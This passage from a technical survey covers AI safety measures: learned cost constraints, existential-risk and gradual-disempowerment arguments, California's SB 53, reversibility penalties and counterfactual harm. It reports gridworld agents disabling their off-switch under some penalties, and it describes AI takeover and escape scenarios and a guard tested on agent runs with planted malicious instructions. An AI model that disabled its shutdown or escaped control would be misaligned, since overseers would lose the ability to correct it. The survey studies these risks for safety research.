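To train a policy, the method requires the sum of log q_t to average at least log 0.9. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so this keeps the estimated share of safe runs at 90% or more. PPO-Lagrangian can enforce this requirement.

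Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. A script labelled a run unsafe if it had more than 25 unsafe steps, but TraCeS had no access to the limit or to which steps were unsafe. It began with a network trained to about 95% accuracy on existing data. The table compares TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to both the limit and which steps were unsafe.

| Task | Reward with known costs | Unsafe steps | Reward with TraCeS | Unsafe steps | Runs labelled for TraCeS |
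|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 | 29.1 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 | 28.3 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 29.1 | 1,611 | 17.1 | 2,993 |

TraCeS kept the average number of unsafe steps at or below 25 on all 12 tasks, usually with somewhat less reward. A simpler model, trained to estimate a cost for each step and a single budget, failed on several tasks and averaged 284 unsafe steps on Hopper.

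The scores are less useful for explaining accumulated harm. The estimated cost typically peaked as the total reached 25 and was highest in the five steps after the run crossed the limit. Earlier unsafe steps produced smaller peaks, although each used as much of the budget. If a reviewer rejected a month of the server's activity for having too many short outages, the model would attribute most of the harm to the last one.

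Delayed harm could cause a similar error. Suppose the agent deletes the logs on Tuesday and the audit fails on Friday. If reviewers judge the run safe through Thursday because nothing has gone wrong yet, the estimated probability of safety will drop on Friday, and the drop will be attributed to the audit instead of the deletion. Low and Kumar's experiments did not test this, since every unsafe step counted towards the total as soon as it happened.

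### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Researchers who study the largest risks from AI similarly disagree about whether to look for one terrible event or a slow decline. They call a catastrophe existential if it causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

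Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have destroyed trust in public information, household devices have become entry points for criminals, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and disinformation prevents governments from coordinating a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack, so a label that covered only the attack would leave out most of what made it catastrophic.

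One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that recovery would be impossible.

In principle, society's resilience could be tracked like a budget, with a warning when it runs low, but that would require a way to measure resilience and a threshold below which collapse becomes likely. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring and simulations to look for such thresholds but doesn't try to set them.

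Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. In their account of gradual disempowerment, AI systems replace people first as workers and then as decision-makers. Over time, AI-generated content shapes culture, and states function without their citizens' participation. As institutions depend less on people, they serve people's interests less, until the change is effectively irreversible. No single replacement needs to be harmful. For example, automating a company's accounts department may benefit both the company and its customers.

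*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, with no single defining event. In its pathway based on the disempowerment argument, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, rather than from changing any one system.

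The main objection is that a slow change leaves time to respond. The AI Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* contrasts this risk with an AI takeover, which people might recognise too late. It argues that society will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins and can use powerful AI to deal with it, provided the AI is not severely misaligned. It also argues that handing some decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, so refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

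This objection is convincing for harm that people can see and reverse. But a slow change can pass a point of no return before its effects are obvious. Among the sepsis patients, early warnings were rare even though the researchers had thousands of records with known outcomes. Nobody has comparable records of societies that lost control to AI, but this lack of evidence also makes it hard to show that a point of no return exists.

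Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that slows it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička concludes that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely and that AI will develop differently in different countries.

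Kasirzadeh mentions resistance to surveillance, but in that account governments respond with even more surveillance, which supports Jedlička's point. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. But resistance might not make the outcome safer. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and expects fear of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict of its own.

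### A single incident in Californian law

Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development to prevent decisive catastrophes. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as regulators track risks to the whole financial system. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, is closer to the decisive view.

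The law does define catastrophic risk by a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or escapes the control of its developer or user. An analysis by a California Assembly committee describes the bill in the same terms.

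The definition therefore excludes harm that reaches these totals only across separate incidents. Ten unrelated thefts of $200 million each by one model would total $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold. The definition also doesn't cover mass unemployment or a gradual loss of political influence, since neither arises from one incident of the listed kinds. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might treat a long, coordinated campaign as one. A decade of separate business decisions would be much harder to describe that way.

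A narrow definition has practical advantages. A developer can test whether its model helps people build weapons, but it can hardly calculate how much it has contributed to a decline in public trust. The threshold also gives regulators a definite rule to enforce.

Developers must report some smaller harms. Losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" if it injures even one person, and the developer must normally report it within 15 days. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of these incidents, which could reveal patterns across them. The Department of Technology must also review some of the law's definitions every year. In AGORA's copy, this review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

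## Measures of whether an action can be undone

An agent that can restore an earlier state may be able to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. Deleting the server's logs is permanent as soon as it happens, even if nobody has thought of an audit, so a rule against permanent changes would have prevented the deletion without a list of forbidden states. Researchers first built this idea into learning agents and have recently applied it to software agents that use tools.

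### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel compare safe exploration to skiing, where a careful skier stays off a slope that leads to a valley with no lift. They require that the agent could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. That probability depends on what the agent knows as well as on what is physically possible. Suppose a robot in a crater has two equally likely maps, one showing the only way out on the left and the other showing it on the right. A way out certainly exists, but if the robot can't reverse a wrong turn, it has only a 50% chance of getting home.

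Checking this condition exactly can take far too long, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. With no safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater. When it had to keep a 100% chance of returning, it could not explore at all. At 98%, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did with no safety condition, and at 70%, more than eleven times as much.

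The required probability of return can be set higher or lower, but each attempt to return either succeeds or fails. The states in this model are positions on the map, so a rover that crushes a scientific instrument and then drives home still counts as having returned successfully.

### Relative reachability

A penalty can measure how much an action closes off, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to do. They start with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

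R(x; y) = the largest achievable value of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If y is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, R is about 0.90. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is the probability of ever getting there, however long it takes.

At each step the agent receives its reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty and d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′. The simplest choice is d = 1 − R(s; s′), where R measures how easily the agent can get back to the baseline. This is close to a binary label, because any irreversible action raises d to its maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one of a hundred vases therefore gets no larger penalty for breaking the rest.

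Relative reachability instead looks at all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

States that have become harder to reach add to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach add nothing.

This measure does grade harm, but on a very compressed scale. A room with 100 vases has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of broken and intact vases. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach every combination from the intact room. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it almost to 1, which is almost twice the penalty for breaking one.

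Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, describe a learned measure that comes much closer to counting broken vases. They train a function h to increase over time while an agent acts at random. States with more broken vases tend to come later, so they get higher values, and the penalty for a step is the increase in h. A hundred broken vases scored about a hundred times as much as one. The agent has to act at random because training on recordings of a skilled repairer could give broken vases lower values than intact ones. The method needs no baseline, but it therefore also penalises the agent for irreversible changes that somebody else causes.

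### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the agent's starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action. They call the last one stepwise inaction.

They tested the penalties in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi task, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. In the vase task, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The box task comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite, and requires the agent to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. Each task also has a score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants.

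The table shows whether agents with a relative reachability penalty behaved badly.

| Task | Bad behaviour | Starting state | Never acting | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away from the customer | Yes | No | No |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward | No | In most versions | No |
| Box | Pushes the box into a corner | No | No | No |

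In the sushi task, eating the sushi is irreversible, so with the starting state as the baseline, the agent avoids a penalty by preventing the meal. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, so using this baseline made behaviour worse. In the vase task, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. When that outcome is the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent removes the deviation by letting the vase break after all. The simpler penalty, based only on getting back to the baseline, failed the box task with all three baselines. Pushing the box either way was irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side of it, so both routes got the maximum penalty.

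Stepwise inaction passed all three tests but can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, both after taking the action and after skipping it. This requires a model of the environment. Calculating relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

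Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stopped acting at almost any moment, the car would crash. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty, because the crash would have ruined them anyway.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures lost abilities instead of lost states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken a machine that the correct goal requires. Because nobody can specify that goal in advance, the agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random.

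Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up the changes compared with waiting:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, wait)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, wait)|

The agent then maximises

r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / [Q₁(s, wait) + … + Qₙ(s, wait)]

where λ sets how cautious it is. The division keeps the penalty on the same scale whatever the sizes of the rewards.

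The penalty covers gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would permit an agent that is about to be shut down to disable its off-switch, since doing so greatly increases what it can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues ran a small test that measured changes against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not. However, penalizing all changes also discourages useful improvements.

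Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworld tasks, including the box task (with a crate) and the vase task. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same things. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could do nothing else afterward, and the penalty for this was λ, which exceeded the reward of 1.

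The version that learned without a model failed the off-switch task because its penalty compared disabling the switch now with waiting only one step. Suppose one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though an agent that kept waiting would be shut down almost at once. Comparing the action with a longer period of inaction corrects this, but again requires a model.

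### A larger test

These gridworlds have at most dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. Standard agents did well at its tasks but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single extra goal. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, which served as the reward for this goal in place of one designed by hand.

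Side effects were counted as disturbance to green cells, relative to how those cells would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
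| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP still worked in a world with billions of states, though unevenly. A much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start, prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but its agents earned somewhat less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, agents with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, which is another failure of the starting-state baseline.

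The researchers evaluated the agents in their training environments. AUP does not prevent serious mistakes during training. The weight of the penalty mattered here too. A moderate increase made the agent more careful, and a larger one made it stop moving.

### Good actions that nobody can undo

Ray and colleagues object that requiring actions to be reversible excludes good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. They accept the requirement as a rule of thumb for some robots but consider it irrelevant to many other problems. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, for instance, the deletion has to be permanent, so an agent that kept a way to restore the data would have failed.

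This objection is strong against a strict rule but weaker against a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with the example of an agent making an omelette. If the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, it can never break the eggs, however valuable the omelette is. With a penalty, it can break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it would still not break a vase to save a few seconds by walking through it.

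However, someone then has to choose the weight, the difficulty that led Ray and colleagues to prefer constraints. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each task and kept the one with the best hidden score, but a designer outside a test environment has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes are at least cautious ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee still requires a yes-or-no label for whether an outcome is undesirable.

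### The server under a reversibility rule

On the server, a rule that permits only reversible actions excludes deleting the logs. Of the five remaining actions, stopping the payment service frees the most space, so the agent chooses it. Its expected loss of 40 is the largest of all six actions. Someone can restart the service after an hour, but that does not recover the missed sales.

A relative reachability penalty gives much the same result. Suppose four yes-or-no facts describe the server, giving 16 possible states: whether the logs exist, whether the production table is in place, whether the payment service is running and whether users have full speed. Deleting the logs makes eight of these states unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Stopping the payment service leaves all 16 reachable, so the penalty is 0. An agent that maximises gigabytes freed minus β times the penalty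 deletes the logs if β is below 20 and stops the payment service if β is above 20. No value of β makes it slow down users, because that frees 10 GB less than stopping the payment service and is no more reversible.

Discounting adds a penalty for the outage, since the states with a running payment service are now an hour away. But it would add the same penalty for an hour's outage of a test service that nobody uses.

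The four facts don't include sales. If the model also recorded completed sales, the outage would put some states permanently out of reach. But if the model recorded every detail, almost everything would count as irreversible, so someone has to decide which details matter. AUP can register the lost sales if one of its goals is to process payments. Even then, if that goal's value covers about 100 hours of payments, the outage reduces it by only 1%, whereas deleting the logs could destroy all the value of a goal that depends on them.

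### Five classes for software agents

A company is unlikely to calculate reachability for every state of its computer systems, but it can classify the tools that its agents use. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, which the agent can write back, and no outsider who has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
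| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough, as with a disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. For example, saving a copy first can move an edit to a private file to R1, though a copy can't undo a disclosure. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

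On the server, deleting the only logs would be R4. Stopping the payment service would be R3, because Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and availability in that class whether or not they are easy to reverse. The agent would therefore have to ask before stopping the service. This is the right result, but it comes from a separate judgement that outages are serious, not from how reversible they are. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines reversibility with severity and recommend assessing severity separately.

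They tested a guard based on these classes on 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, 949 of which contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule, which asks before any action that writes data, would have done so in 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

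All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read some data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about reversibility than it seems. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. The five classes also did not reduce interruptions, even though they let agents make restorable changes freely. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, 651 would have included at least one request for approval.

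The guard also reduces the classes to two outcomes. By default, it prompts a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions and doesn't intervene for R0 and R1, so a purchase with a small cancellation fee triggers the same question as publishing a secret. The class can still help the person answer, provided it is correct. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the existing labels, and 67 were higher. Sufi kept the label for only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable.

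### When undoing does damage

Some of the disagreement arises because whether an action can be undone depends on circumstances, so an action such as closing a browser tab has no single correct class. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

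Restoring the earlier state can also be the wrong aim. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both changes. This happened in every such test, even though the restored file matched the original exactly. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve. Similarly, dropping a database table that the agent had created erased a row that someone had since added.

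The sushi agent made a related mistake. In both cases the starting state is the wrong one to restore, because other people have acted in the meantime. A good undo leads to the state that would exist if everyone else had acted but the agent had not.

### Scores for partial recovery

Cancelling a flight for a fee recovers most of the money. *POLAR*, a system that checks an agent's actions before they happen, gives such cases a score between 0 and 1. To build it, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, wrote down what could reverse each tool's effects and how confident they were, expressed as a weight w. Before the agent changes anything, the system searches these entries for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, and scores each step:

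- An exact inverse scores w.
- An inverse that works only under certain conditions scores w if they hold, and otherwise 0.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is a fraction set in advance.
- A step that permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, for example, a cancellation scores 0.81. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. Ten cancellations at 0.81 therefore score the same as one, although the agent pays ten fees.

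In the main experiments, *POLAR* blocked any change that scored below 0.80, which turned the score back into a yes-or-no decision. The choice of cut-off can matter a great deal. In a separate set of logged airline decisions, 37% had a recovery path that met a threshold of 0.80, but only 18% had one that met 0.85.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse on retail tasks, where the reward of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This drop illustrates Ray and colleagues' objection, because *POLAR* had often blocked the model from processing returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request.

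It is also unclear whether the partial scores helped. When *POLAR* accepted only exact inverses on the airline tasks, it blocked nearly every change because no tool had one. One model's task reward still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full system. Task reward is not a direct measure of harm, so the experiment can't show how much damage either version prevented.

### How often agents do something irreversible

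Most agent actions appear to be reversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

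Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks may include one. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably more concentrated, but Anthropic examined calls one at a time and could not link them into tasks. The sample also gives more weight to work with many small steps, such as programming, which accounted for nearly half of the calls. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real actions. A count of irreversible actions also treats an awkward email the same as a destroyed database, although Anthropic graded risk separately on a scale from 1 to 10.

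The figure depends on the definition too. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and Waghmare and Sufi also treat messages to outsiders as irreversible. But Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. They are concerned with users changing their instructions while the agent is working. A correction may be enough for that purpose, but it is not enough if the email contained a password.

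Zhai and colleagues use four classes, but they also summarise a task by the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. This ratio doesn't distinguish sending a correctable email from deleting unique data, since neither has an exact inverse. A designer can still use it, before the agent starts, to estimate how difficult a change of plan could be. Zhai and colleagues prove that once a compensable action conflicts with new instructions, no planning method can avoid the need for compensation, so the designer would have to provide more reversible tools.

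An action that someone could reverse in principle may be permanent in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment. To reverse the effects of a false memory, a system must record which decisions relied on that memory when it acts, and most of the surveyed systems did not.

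## Estimating harm against what would have happened otherwise

A good undo restores what would have happened without the agent, and harm can be defined by comparison with the same baseline. According to the counterfactual comparative account, a widely held view in philosophy, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. This account compares how well off people are, whereas the baselines used for side effects compare states of the world, such as intact and broken vases. It therefore needs no list of forbidden states, but it depends on facts about events that never took place.

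### Harm and benefit as separate quantities

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. Suppose an agent takes action a and the outcome is y. Let y* be the outcome that a chosen baseline action would have had for the same person, and let U measure how good an outcome is for them. Then

h(a, y) = the sum over all y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

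Only outcomes that would have been better than the actual one add to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaging both over the possible outcomes of an action splits its advantage over the baseline into two parts:

expected utility of a − expected utility of the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility accepts one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm, h, from the utility, so that each unit of harm needs more than 1 + λ units of benefit to justify it.

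Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. To work out who would have lived without treatment, the paper uses a structural causal model, in which hidden facts about each patient determine the outcome of every possible action. Here the hidden facts are whether the patient can survive the disease unaided, whether treatment 1 works on them and whether they are allergic to treatment 2. If these facts are independent, 100 patients divide up as follows:

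| With and without treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 50 | 40 |
| Lives only with treatment (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Lives only without treatment (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save a net 30 patients, but treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

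A label that marks death as catastrophic applies to 20 patients in each column. A graded penalty or a limit on tail risk can't distinguish the two treatments either, because they have the same distribution of outcomes. The treatments differ in what would have happened to the same patients otherwise.

### Why a better score does not solve the problem

A designer could give a death after treatment 2 a higher cost than a death after treatment 1. That works for these patients, but Richens and colleagues prove that no score based only on the situation, the action and the outcome is reliable when circumstances change. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Provided that no action is better than another whatever its outcome, for every such score some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the score favour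 a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new environment.

Two invented cities illustrate the proof. In both, half of untreated patients recover and 80% recover on either drug A or drug B. A drug's harm is the share of patients it kills who would have lived without it. Drug A's harm is 10% in both cities. In the first city, everyone drug B kills would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. In the second, they would all have lived, so its harm is 20%. The two cities' records look the same, so a score calculated from them ranks the drugs the same way in both, even though the right choice is drug B in the first city and drug A in the second.

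The proof shows that such a change exists but doesn't show that it is likely. It also compares only actions other than the baseline. A score that always favours the baseline is never strictly harmful, because the baseline causes no harm relative to itself. However, an agent with that score would never treat anyone. The harm-penalised utility avoids strictly harmful actions in every environment, provided the agent has the correct causal model of each one.

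Penalising risk is not a substitute either. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make an extra trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant penalised for variance never makes the trade, although the trade would leave nobody worse off. It either multiplies the investment or cancels it, because it treats market losses the same as losses it causes. An assistant penalised for harm makes the trade if λ is at least about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

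### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues applied the method to aripiprazole, using a published model of how the dose affects symptoms in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The model came from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and the baseline was a dose of zero. Average improvement was largest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with 0.2% less average improvement than the maximum halved the expected harm, and one with 2% less cut it by 90%.

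These percentages describe a very small quantity. With the parameters in the paper's appendix, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. Only about 0.4% of patients would have been better off without the drug, which is why it takes such a large λ to move the dose by 2 mg. The experiment shows that an agent can sometimes avoid most of the harm while giving up little of the benefit, but it shows this only in a case where the expected harm was already small.

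The calculation also assumes that the random part of a patient's outcome would have been the same without the drug, so that part cancels out of the comparison. No trial can check this directly, because no patient can take the drug and go without it at the same time.

### The server against two baselines

In the server example, this account of harm requires a baseline action. The table compares each action's loss with the loss from two possible baselines, waiting and clearing caches. For now, we assume that waiting always causes a loss of exactly 10.

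| Action | Space freed | Loss | Expected harm relative to waiting | Expected harm relative to clearing caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 GB | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Clear caches | 5 GB | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 60 GB | 60 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Move a production table | 30 GB | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the payment service for an hour | 50 GB | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Slow down users | 40 GB | 8 | 0 | 6 |

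If the agent must not cause any expected harm relative to waiting, it slows down users, because that frees the most space of the four permitted actions. If harm is instead measured relative to clearing caches, slowing down users is harmful, so the agent moves the production table.

Deleting the logs fails both tests even though its expected loss of 6 is lower than the 10 from waiting. It fails because a rule against harm counts the expected harm of 5 relative to waiting but doesn't count the expected benefit of 9. Whether leaving out the benefit is sensible depends on whether the same people gain and lose. For a single company that deletes logs every month, the good months can make up for the bad ones, but a patient who dies of an allergic reaction gains nothing when other patients recover.

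The table also combines the company's losses with its customers' losses, which can hide harm to either. If waiting harms only the company and slowing down users harms only the users, then slowing them down leaves them worse off by 8, even compared with waiting.

A bad baseline can make almost any action look harmless. Suppose the company has always stopped the payment service when the disk fills up, and the designer uses this routine as the baseline. Stopping the service then counts as harmless, and the agent does it because it frees more space than any other action that counts as harmless.

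Richens and colleagues accept that someone has to choose the baseline, and treat that choice as part of the question. One compares a drug with no treatment to find out whether it is harmful, but a doctor's decision with standard care to find out whether the doctor was negligent. A doctor who fails to give a required treatment therefore harms the patient, while a passer-by who doesn't help and has no duty to does not. This is reasonable, but it means the formula doesn't determine what the agent owes to whom. On the server, clearing caches is the better baseline if any competent administrator would have done at least that much.

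### A causal test and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the baseline action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for them than the default utility.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

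The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. Suppose Batman decides not to give Robin golf clubs. Robin would have been better off with them, but he had no reason to expect any, so the decision does not harm him. If Batman had bought him new clubs every season for years, the default would be higher and the same decision could be harmful.

The causal test deals with harms that would have happened anyway. In a case from the philosophical literature, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on a simple comparison the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed. One such fact is that the cannonball killed nobody. With that held fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack,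 so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by excluding some causal paths from the comparison, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose paths to suit the desired answer.

Holding facts fixed can also lead to a doubtful verdict. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier who is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. By the counterfactual formula, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. By the causal test, the officer did harm the soldier, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired. Most people would probably agree with the formula here and with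 the causal test in Batman's case, so neither method always gives the intuitive answer.

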